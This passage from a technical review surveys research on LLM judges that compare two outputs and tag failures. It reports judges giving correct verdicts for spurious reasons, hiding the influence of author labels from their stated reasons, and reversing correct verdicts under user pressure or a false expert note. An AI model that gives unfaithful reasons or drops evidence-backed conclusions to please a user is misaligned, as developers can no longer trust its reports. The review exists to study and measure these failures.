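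The tag for running out of time was one of those that failed, although a log usually records a timeout explicitly. With a short definition, its kappa was 0.48. When the researchers added elaborate instructions to give the tag priority, the judge stopped using it and kappa fell to 0. They also found that asking a separate yes-or-no question for each tag worked worse than asking the judge to choose from the whole list. Beesetty's success with a single yes-or-no question therefore may not extend to a long list of tags.

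Other studies also suggest that concrete definitions help people and judges agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people classified the causes of 30 judging errors with a kappa of 0.957, which the researchers attribute to categories based on observable behaviour. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a person with an LLM judge on 521 fields in bibliographic references. Kappa was 0.67, but rose to 0.84 when two types of field were excluded. The judge was stricter than the person on those, for example when a reference gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published paper's.

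Judges usually agree with people more on broad categories than on specific ones. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 45 types of failure in AI-run research projects. A judge that saw only the transcript had a kappa of 0.53 with experts on the specific types and 0.62 on the four groups containing them. A judge with all the project files and more detailed instructions scored 0.75 and 0.83. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models also sometimes identified the broad category but struggled with specific errors.

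A developer can use a broader tag, such as "button does not work", when the judge can't consistently tell more specific tags apart, but the broader tag gives less information about what to repair.

### From single outputs to pairs

All these agreement figures come from labels on single outputs. The problem with test order applies equally to pairs, because it affects any method that gives one label to an output with several faults. It is harder to detect when the judge itself chooses a single main reason, because there is no program in which a developer can reverse the order of the tests.

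Instructions probably affect how a judge labels pairs too, although these studies didn't test it. A pairwise prompt can also define a tag too broadly, encourage the judge to find faults, or give it different information than people receive. But the agreement figures for single sites don't apply to pairs. A kappa of 0.6 for "dead button" on single sites wouldn't show how well a judge can decide which of two sites has the worse buttons.

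If a judge marks each site separately, a mistake on either one can spoil the comparison. If it marks 90% of sites correctly and its mistakes on the two sites are independent, both marks will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Showing the judge both sites together might help, because a working button makes a broken one easier to notice, but it could also make the judge exaggerate small differences.

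The wrong answers in the maths study also differ from ordinary losing outputs because, apart from the faulty translations, each one contained a mistake. A losing website may have no fault, or the same fault as the winner. Agreement on why a known failure occurred therefore doesn't show that a judge will recognise when there is nothing to tag.

None of these studies can show what moved a voter, because the people were labelling outputs, not explaining their own votes.

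A developer who wants to use tags on pairs therefore needs a separate test, in which two people and the judge label the same pairs with the same instructions. The developer should then calculate agreement for each tag, both on whether the defect is present and on which output is worse. If a fault occurs in 1% of losing sites, a random sample of 200 pairs will include only about two examples, so the developer will have to look for more before deciding whether the judge can recognise it.

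## Can a judge be right about the winner and wrong about the reason?

Having people tag hundreds of pairs is slow, so a developer may instead check how often the judge picks the output that people voted for. This is weaker evidence about the judge's reasons than it seems, because with only two outputs to choose from, a judge is often right by luck. Suppose it understands the difference in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. It will get about 20 of the guesses right, so about 80 of its verdicts will be correct, but a quarter of those will have no sound reason behind them.

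Checking the judge's verdict is useless for informed tagging, because the judge is told which output lost. A correct verdict is then no evidence that its tags are right.

In 2026 several research groups began to score the judge's reason separately from its choice of winner. Some compare the reason with reasons that people wrote. Others plant an error in one answer and check whether the judge's reason mentions it.

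### Matching a judge's reasons to people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used HelpSteer3, a collection in which expert annotators compared two answers and explained their choices. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on each pair into separate points and drops vague remarks, repetitions and contradictions. The test uses 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.
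2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another LLM compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that makes the same point with the same key details scores 1. One that is too vague to locate the problem scores 0.
4. A program finds the set of matches with the highest total, using each reason only once, so that one sweeping complaint can't count as several matches.

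The result is called Rationale Consistency:

Rationale Consistency = average over all pairs of (total match score / number of human points)

In one pair, a user asked for short ads for a game called Tips that included the idea of playing in advance and kept to a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B, noting that A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the experts' four points and scored 75%. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". It didn't check the length of either answer and scored 0.

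Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini picked the experts' choice about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap. The best of the 19 models, all current in 2025, had a Rationale Consistency of only about 40%. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", but the test shows only that a judge can reach the experts' verdict without finding the same faults, not that it intends to deceive.

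A judge may raise a sound point that no annotator mentioned, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. The measure can also overrate a judge, because it doesn't penalize false reasons. A judge that matches three points and invents two more scores the same as one whose other two reasons are true. This is a serious gap for failure tagging, because a false tag can send a developer to fix something that works.

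The score also doesn't show which point decided the vote. One of the experts' four points about the ads was a fault in the winner. o3 earned credit for noticing it, although that fault can't explain why the other answer lost.

### How training on verdicts affects reasons

Many of these judges are generative reward models, which write a reason and a verdict and whose verdicts then serve as the reward for training other models. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues compared this with a reward that also depends on the reasons:

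reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The reason score is higher when the judge puts the reasons that match people's near the top of its list. Suppose people gave two reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match them. The share of the judge's reasons that have matched so far is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The score averages these shares, giving (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. If the second and third reasons had matched instead, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

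| Training | Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Rationale Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Correct verdicts rewarded | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Correct verdicts and matching reasons rewarded | 37.2% | 25.3% |

During training, the two methods picked the winner almost equally well, so a developer watching only the verdicts would have missed the decline in the second row. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Such a reason can't support a tag that says the loser was worse. For example, "Site B has legible text" doesn't show that site A is worse, because A's text may be legible too.

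Rewarding the reasons nearly eliminated one-sided praise. But the gain on creative writing, which was not in the training data, was only about 1.4 points. A judge trained on reasons for one kind of output may therefore not explain losses any better on another. Rewarding reasons without verdicts led the model to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem on HelpSteer3. Training the judge on verdicts alone improved its final choices, but its criteria moved further from people's, and it became less accurate on the criteria it shared with them.

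### Correct verdicts with flawed reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask a simpler question about each correct verdict: did the reason identify the decisive difference? In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation and is upset. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but says it is better because it has bullet points. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as a share:

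spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a flawed reason / all correct verdicts

The results for some of the judges on HelpSteer3, all of them 2025 models, were as follows:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with a flawed reason | Verdict and reason both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
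| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

RRM-32B was trained specifically to judge, and its verdicts are about as accurate as Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same smaller model, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on their tests. The two judges also differ in other ways, so differences in their reasons may not fully explain the gap.

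The standard for a sound reason comes largely from one model, Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into a single explanation. Two other benchmarks had no human comments, so Gemini was told the winner and wrote an explanation to fit, which is effectively informed tagging. If the answers had no material differences, it was prompted to justify the result by minor factors such as tone or formatting.

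Gemini 3 Pro also graded the judges' reasons, and when it was itself the judge it had the lowest rate of flawed reasons, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. It may well be a good judge, but its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself. People checked its grading of 53 reasons from Qwen3-14B and mostly agreed with it (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but that check can't show whether Gemini favours its own reasoning.

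R-Align's training rule gives a reward of 1 if the verdict and the reason are both right, and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-14B with this rule cut its share of flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%, while rewarding verdicts alone raised it to 46.9%. Verdict-only training doesn't always make reasons worse, though. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it lowered the share slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

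A strict rule also penalizes a judge for giving a valid reason that the reference explanation omits. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule. A correct verdict always earns 1 point, plus a bonus for covering the right points accurately, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs have human comments. A helper model learns from those comments what a good explanation should mention, then writes checklists for the other 48,000 pairs. Judges trained this way picked the better answer more often than judges trained on verdicts alone.

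### Coherent reasons for the wrong choice

A judge can pick the wrong winner and still give a reason that a reader finds convincing. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven languages: English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Fifteen annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

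A separate reason for each criterion makes it easier to see what the overall preference did not depend on. Annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs, but called only 13.8% a tie overall. In at least 58.6% of pairs, therefore, they preferred one answer without finding it more truthful, and "less truthful" would be the wrong tag for the losing answer.

To score the judges' reasons automatically, Mikhailov and colleagues used a language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Two of their measures matter most here:

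- Coverage is the degree to which the points in the human reason follow from the judge's reason, averaged over sentences.
- Self-consistency is how often the judge's reason implies the judge's own verdict.

A judge is self-consistent when its reasons support its own verdict, so "Site A's text is hard to read, so site B is better" is self-consistent even if the voter preferred A. The most self-consistent judge isn't necessarily the one with the highest coverage, which measures how much of what people found the judge also finds. Among the 12 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most self-consistent, at 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage, at 39.3%, but its self-consistency was only 70.9%.

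When the verdict was wrong, 65.8% of the judge's reasons supported it. These reasons covered 21–23% of what the human reasons contained, compared with 36–39% for reasons behind correct verdicts. The automatic method probably understates how coherent the reasons for wrong verdicts were. In a separate check in English, Norwegian and Urdu, people read judges' reasons without seeing the answers and said which answer each reason favoured. For wrong verdicts, they picked the judge's mistaken choice in 87% of cases and the correct answer in 2%.

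A developer can't spot a bad explanation by checking whether it makes sense, then.

Judges also pick winners where people see ties. On 8.9% of all comparisons, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator, who had called most of those pairs ties. All five might still name a fault if asked to tag the supposed loser. But only one person labelled each pair, though others reviewed the work, so some of these apparent errors may reflect an unusual annotator.

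### Planting a known flaw

Human reasons leave some doubt about what the right answer is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, remove most of it by creating the flaw themselves. They took questions with known answers in medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o prepared a correct answer and a second version with one planted error. There are four types of error, illustrated here with an invented sentence, "In adults, poor sleep often causes headaches":

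| Error type | What changes | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | A plausible but unsupported claim appears | "In adults, poor sleep often causes headaches by thinning the blood" |
| Logical reversal | A logical relationship flips | "In adults, headaches often cause poor sleep" |
| Overclaim | A cautious statement becomes absolute | "In adults, poor sleep always causes headaches" |
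| Omission | An essential condition disappears | "Poor sleep often causes headaches" |

The benchmark has 523 pairs of each type. The judge reads both answers, writes a short reason and picks the better one. If the verdict is correct, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the reason against both answers and a label for the type of error. A reason such as "Answer A is more accurate" fails because it doesn't identify the error. A reason that names a different error also fails, even if that error is real.

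On the full set, most judges chose correctly more than 90% of the time on most types of test, and the grader accepted 622 of the 700 reasons it checked (89%). To show differences between the judges more clearly, Li and colleagues made a hard subset of 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on omissions | Correct verdicts whose reason named the error (95% interval) |
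|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 85.7% (57–100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5% | 91.7% (75–100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 83.3% (50–100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 44.4% (11–78%) |

The two Gemini models' scores are far apart, but their intervals overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score and both ends of its interval are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the grader checked only about nine of its reasons. The paper calls this measure exploratory.

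Checking a judge's reasons only when its verdict is correct can also make a weak judge look better than it is. When GPT-4o-mini's verdict was right, its reason identified the error 75% of the time, but its verdict was wrong so often that it got both the verdict and the reason right on only 20.3% of the hard pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right on 76.9%. A developer who will use every tag the judge produces needs this combined figure.

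Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the hard subset, 89.7%, but scored only 59.2% on omissions, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are for verdicts, not reasons, but a judge that doesn't notice a missing condition can hardly give it as the reason. On a second hard set, built without looking at the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first overall but scored 36.7% on omissions, though the set had only 30 omission pairs. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini scored higher on those pairs, at 56.7% and 51.7%, but too close to guessing to show any skill at finding omissions.

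Websites can omit things too, such as a bakery's opening hours. A judge that looks for visible faults may miss these omissions, and a tag list that covers only visible faults won't prompt it to check for them.

### Newer models and subtler flaws

All seven of those judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper. The other is a copy with a planted flaw in the method, such as letting test data leak into training. The edit typically changes 2% of the text.

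Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to judge. The researchers had removed pairs that a group of models found easy, so these scores would be higher on ordinary material.

To find out whether some correct verdicts were luck, the study examined cases where a model chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. A grader, Claude Opus 4.7, received a description of the planted flaw and checked whether the model's reason for the correct choice identified it. The reason did so in more than 86% of cases for the more capable models, including 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and in 75.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Recent models can therefore usually name a planted flaw when they choose correctly, even if they might choose differently in the other order.

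The researchers also read the reasoning behind mistaken verdicts. One model detected that the altered proposal leaked information, but counted its open disclosure of the leak as a strength and preferred it to the original. In the bakery prompts, asking separately whether a defect is present and which site is worse would expose this kind of mistake.

After people reviewed a sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. In the other 14%, the planted flaw may not make the altered proposal clearly worse.

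### Training without reference explanations

Human reasons are expensive, and planted errors don't look much like the differences in ordinary votes. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose a method called DeCert that needs only votes. It scores each reason on three qualities:

- Soundness: the evidence is real, and each conclusion follows from it.
- Coverage: the reason deals with the important differences between the answers. An LLM lists these differences without seeing the judge's reasons or verdicts.
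- Decision support: the points that survive the first check are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so two high scores can't make up for a very low third score. For example, a reason that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 0.43, whereas an average would give it 0.63.

DeCert samples eight judgments of each pair of answers. If all eight pick the correct winner, verdict-only training gets no signal from them. DeCert instead trains the judge to prefer the judgment with the best reasons over the one with the worst. In a test based on Wang and colleagues' human reasons, a score that accounts for the order of the reasons rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Without training on these pairs of correct judgments, it reached only 22.1%.

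Sun and colleagues also edited one answer so that an important point was no longer true, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed to match. For a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of explanations that did so rose from 64.5% to 88.9% after training. This is a useful test for failure tags, because if a tag stays the same after the fault it names is fixed, it wasn't based on the evidence. But, as the paper acknowledges, passing the test doesn't show that the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict.

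### What human reasons and planted errors can establish

Human annotators' reasons can cover qualities that nobody can plant as errors, such as sympathy in an answer or the appeal of a photograph. They are also the only evidence here of why the annotators chose as they did, though people can misreport their own reasons. When a judge's reason doesn't match any the annotator gave, the mismatch is hard to interpret, because the judge may have invented a fault or found a real one that the annotator missed or didn't bother to write down.

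Planting an error in one of two answers tests a judge's reasons more clearly, but more narrowly. The error is a known difference between the answers, so a judge that gives a different reason for the loss has missed at least one real difference. But no one voted on these pairs, and each is built to have one main flaw, so success doesn't show that a judge can identify a voter's reason or choose among several flaws.

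Both approaches usually rely on another model to grade the reasons, and the graders have had little testing. Wang and colleagues found that two graders gave nearly identical Rationale Consistency scores, but both graders could be making the same mistakes. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, one person checked 120 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 91.7%. In all ten disagreements, six of which concerned omissions, the grader had rejected a reason that the person accepted. The person could see the grader's decisions, which probably raised the agreement.

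A fixed tag list makes a developer less dependent on a grader. To test the tag "dead button", the developer can copy a working bakery site, disable the order button in the copy and give both sites to the judge with the blind prompt. A program can then check whether the judge marked the defect present in the copy and absent from the original. A person needs to read only the quoted evidence, in case the judge tagged the copy because of a different button.

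The developer should also include some pairs of identical, working sites. Any tag that says one site in such a pair is worse is false, so counting these tags shows how often the judge gives a reason for a difference that doesn't exist.

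## Experiments that change labels, order or style but not content

Disabling a button tests whether a judge notices a real difference between two websites. Another experiment keeps the websites the same and changes a cue, which is something the judge sees that isn't evidence of quality, such as the order of the sites, a note about who made them, or the statement of which one lost. If the tags then change by more than chance would explain, the websites' faults can't be the cause. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people for almost fifty years, and their results matter here because researchers often check a judge's reasons against human ones.

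### Reasons for choices that people did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

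Petter Johansson and colleagues later had people choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu used the same trick on votes about AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. After each of ten choices, Wu showed the participant one answer alone on a new page, said they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Four of the ten times, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%.

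| What the explanation described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |
| Features of the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Features of the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

The 91% alone understates how reliable the reasons were. More than a third of them still fitted the original choice, presumably because people remembered what they had liked, and only about a fifth fitted the substitute. Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check.

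In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a different answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A developer who relied on that reason would credit the wrong answer with accuracy.

Participants could not look back at the other answer, which probably made the swaps harder to notice. A developer who asks voters for reasons should therefore keep both outputs on the screen. Even then, a vague reason such as "good response" is poor evidence because it would fit either output.

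### Telling judges that they chose the other answer

Wu gave fifteen LLM judges a similar test on 200 pairs. Each judge chose an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine judges accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

The judges had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. In a second version, the judges first gave their choice without reasons. Acceptance then rose significantly for four of the fifteen judges. DeepSeek-R1's went from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original choice was still in the conversation. Six judges almost always caught the mistake with or without their earlier reasons.

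Mild social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message reported the judge's choice correctly but added that the user thought the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The 13 judges that received this version changed their choice at a median rate of 91.4%.

A judge can check a report of its own earlier choice by reading the conversation, but it can't check a report of how a person voted. If it is comparing two bakery websites, for example, nothing in the sites shows which one the person preferred. The judge therefore makes no mistake by believing a false report of the vote, unless it lets the report change how it describes the sites. If told that site A lost, it may reasonably look harder at A, but it shouldn't say that a working button is broken.

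The pressure condition is closer to informed tagging because it gives the judge a person's opinion. But the judge had to give a new verdict, and a judge might change its verdict under pressure while still describing the faults correctly. A developer who asks for a verdict and then reveals the vote should at least avoid treating the judge's change of mind as confirmation.

The wording of an informed prompt can also separate the two questions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model explain the preferences of a reward model. The prompt names the preferred answer and asks for possible causes, including unnecessary length or a confident tone. It tells the model to explain the preference, "not which response is actually better." Given a similar instruction, a judge could suggest that a voter liked the longer website for its length, and not tag the shorter one as defective.

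### Source labels on near-identical summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels change a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. Judges compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- True: the labels state whether an LLM or a traditional program wrote each summary.
- Flipped: the two labels change places.
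- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that give no useful information.
- Revealed later: the judge first sees the flipped labels, then learns the true ones and can revise its verdict.

In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality and even the "true" labels were partly invented. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

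The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With a basic prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation, they chose summary 1 this often in 1,000 comparisons:

| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
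| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show that the judges based their verdicts on what the labels said. If they had simply preferred whichever summary was labeled as LLM-written, flipping the labels should have moved them to summary 2, which didn't happen for any of the five. The paper contradicts itself about this result, saying in one place that the judges ignored the misleading labels and in another that they followed them.

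The basic prompt allowed ties, but no judge gave one. A second prompt asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Judges using this prompt called 71–84% of the pairs ties without labels, but only 8–22% with true labels. This is worrying for informed tagging, because an irrelevant label led the judges to pick a winner in pairs they would otherwise have considered equal.

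The explanations changed too, even where the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite, the average change was 0.75–0.81. That is implausibly large for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The share of explanations whose language matched the label was about 43% for Mistral, 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three models. Software made both measurements by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and people didn't check the results.

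### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a method that makes the judge commit to its evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on both summaries for each of the four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. The notes become final. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores, gives a verdict, and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

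Judges that were shown flipped labels and then given the true ones revised 75–85% of their verdicts under the basic and criterion prompts, and 5–22% with locked evidence.

Part of this improvement comes from ties. With locked evidence, judges called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and adding labels barely changed that rate. A tie was usually the right answer because the pairs were so similar, but such pairs can't show whether the method would also hide a real difference.

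The revision rates may also reflect a response to being corrected rather than trust in labels. In separate runs of the basic prompt, Mistral always chose summary 1, whether the labels were true or flipped. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the true labels replaced the flipped ones partway through. Wu's judges similarly gave way when a user asked them to reconsider.

Two further tests changed the style of one summary. The first added redundant text, and the second made the tone more assertive without changing the facts. The table shows the ranges across the five judges.

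| Prompt | Shift towards padded summary | Explanations echoing the padding | Shift towards assertive summary | Explanations echoing the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Four criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Locked evidence | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

The ordinary criterion prompt did worst. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency make a judge more likely to reward an assertive tone. A judge can similarly reward extra length and label it "detail". A rubric alone is therefore not enough to keep style from affecting the tags.

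The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between judges may be noise. Even so, evidence locking is easy to try. For the bakery sites, a developer could save the judge's answer to the blind prompt, then tell the judge which site lost and ask which of the recorded differences might have mattered. The judge could still pick the wrong difference, but it couldn't add a fault after being given the result.

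### Influences that judges do not mention

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that reading a judge's reasons often fails to reveal its bias. They gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The prompt added an invented statement about each text, for example that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the statements swapped the second time.

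The researchers measured how much the swap changed how often the judge chose the first text, and how often its reasons mentioned the statement. On factual answers, the average change was about 18 percentage points, and 10% of the judges' reasons mentioned the statement. On creative texts, the average change was 23 points, and 2% of the reasons mentioned it. Claude 3 Haiku preferred stories dated 2025 over stories dated 1950 by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date.

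Qwen3-235B referred to the labels more often than most judges, but not always to the ones that influenced it:

| Label | Factual answers: change in choices | Factual answers: reasons mentioning it | Creative texts: change in choices | Creative texts: reasons mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Human or LLM | 7 points | 2% | 25 points | 0% |
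| Old or young author | 17 points | 0% | 20 points | 0% |
| Black or white author | −3 points | 46% | 5 points | 4% |

The author's ethnicity appeared in almost half of one judge's reasons for factual answers but hardly affected its choices. The author's age did affect that judge's choices, though it was never among the reasons given. Gender had little effect on the choices of any of the six judges and appeared in none of their reasons.

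Some changes in this study are reasonable, because a date can be relevant to a factual question. An answer from 1950 may be out of date. That reason doesn't apply to stories, where some of the largest changes occurred. The six models are also old now. The problem may be worse for failure tags than for free text, since a judge choosing from a list that contains only faults can't report that a label influenced it.

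Another approach is to test whether the stated reason affects the choice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) examines cases where the stated reason was that the candidate's profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death. Supplying the missing fact changed the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26).

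But the irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the candidate the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned, so some of a repair's effect may come from adding text in the right place, regardless of its content. A developer who repairs the bakery's order button to see whether the judge's verdict changes should also try an unrelated edit of similar size.

### A false note from an expert

The experiments so far mostly used older models that could only read text. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could use tools to check the facts. The judges decided whether an AI agent had succeeded at tasks such as moving data between databases or fixing software.

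Each judge assessed every case three times without a note, and the majority decided its verdict. It then assessed the case three more times with a note saying that an expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The false note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their originally correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. They reversed about one in ten even when the remark came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work.

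Judges often had enough evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but failed the agent because of the note. Another model classified the harmful changes by cause. For the two Claude judges, it attributed 67–75% to cases like this one, where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. These judges also changed their verdicts slightly more often when they had investigated for longer. A judge that clicks the order button might therefore still be swayed by a misleading statement about which site lost.

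In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined failed attempts and marked each of seven or nine failure categories as present or absent. The researchers then added notes with different wording and counted how many more categories it marked as present. A note asserting that a category was present had a much larger effect than one asking the model to check for it. The effect was larger when the note came from an expert than from an earlier LLM judge, and larger with "definitely" than with "might". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

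There was no answer key for the tags, and the attempts had failed, so some of the extra tags may have been correct. The notes also asserted particular faults, whereas an informed tagging prompt usually states only which output lost, which may be less suggestive. Nobody has compared the two. Until someone does, it seems safer to write "check whether site A has any of these faults" than "explain what is wrong with site A".

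### The order of the outputs

Every pairwise prompt has to present the two outputs in some order, which gives the judge a cue. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that when two responses were swapped, the small Llama3-8B failed to reverse its answer 76.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 25.3% of the time. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs, in which one model had written both responses. Having judges write their own rubrics first reduced the inconsistency by 16.1%. People were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult pairs, so some of the inconsistency comes from how close the responses are.

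Using a stronger model as the judge reduces some biases but doesn't eliminate them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Harmless padding also had less effect on stronger judges. However, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a prejudice in comparisons that grows with model size, and advises against relying on comparisons for ambiguous tasks.

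These figures describe verdicts, and far less is known about how order affects the reasons judges give. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* included a swapped order, but Li and colleagues did not use the reasons from the swapped order when they scored the judges' explanations. A developer can drop failure tags that change with the order, as CriterAlign does with order-dependent results.

### Whether comparing makes judges more superficial

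Judges may be more easily distracted when they see two outputs together. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this by having a judge either compare two answers directly or score each alone, with the higher score winning. They used MT-Bench, which contains ordinary model answers with human votes, and the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't.

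Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy, PRePair, that combines the two methods. The judge analyses each answer separately, then reads both analyses before comparing the answers. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice.

| Judge and test | Scored alone | Compared directly | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, misleading answers | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4, misleading answers | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
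| GPT-4o, misleading answers | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary answers | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4, ordinary answers | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary answers | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

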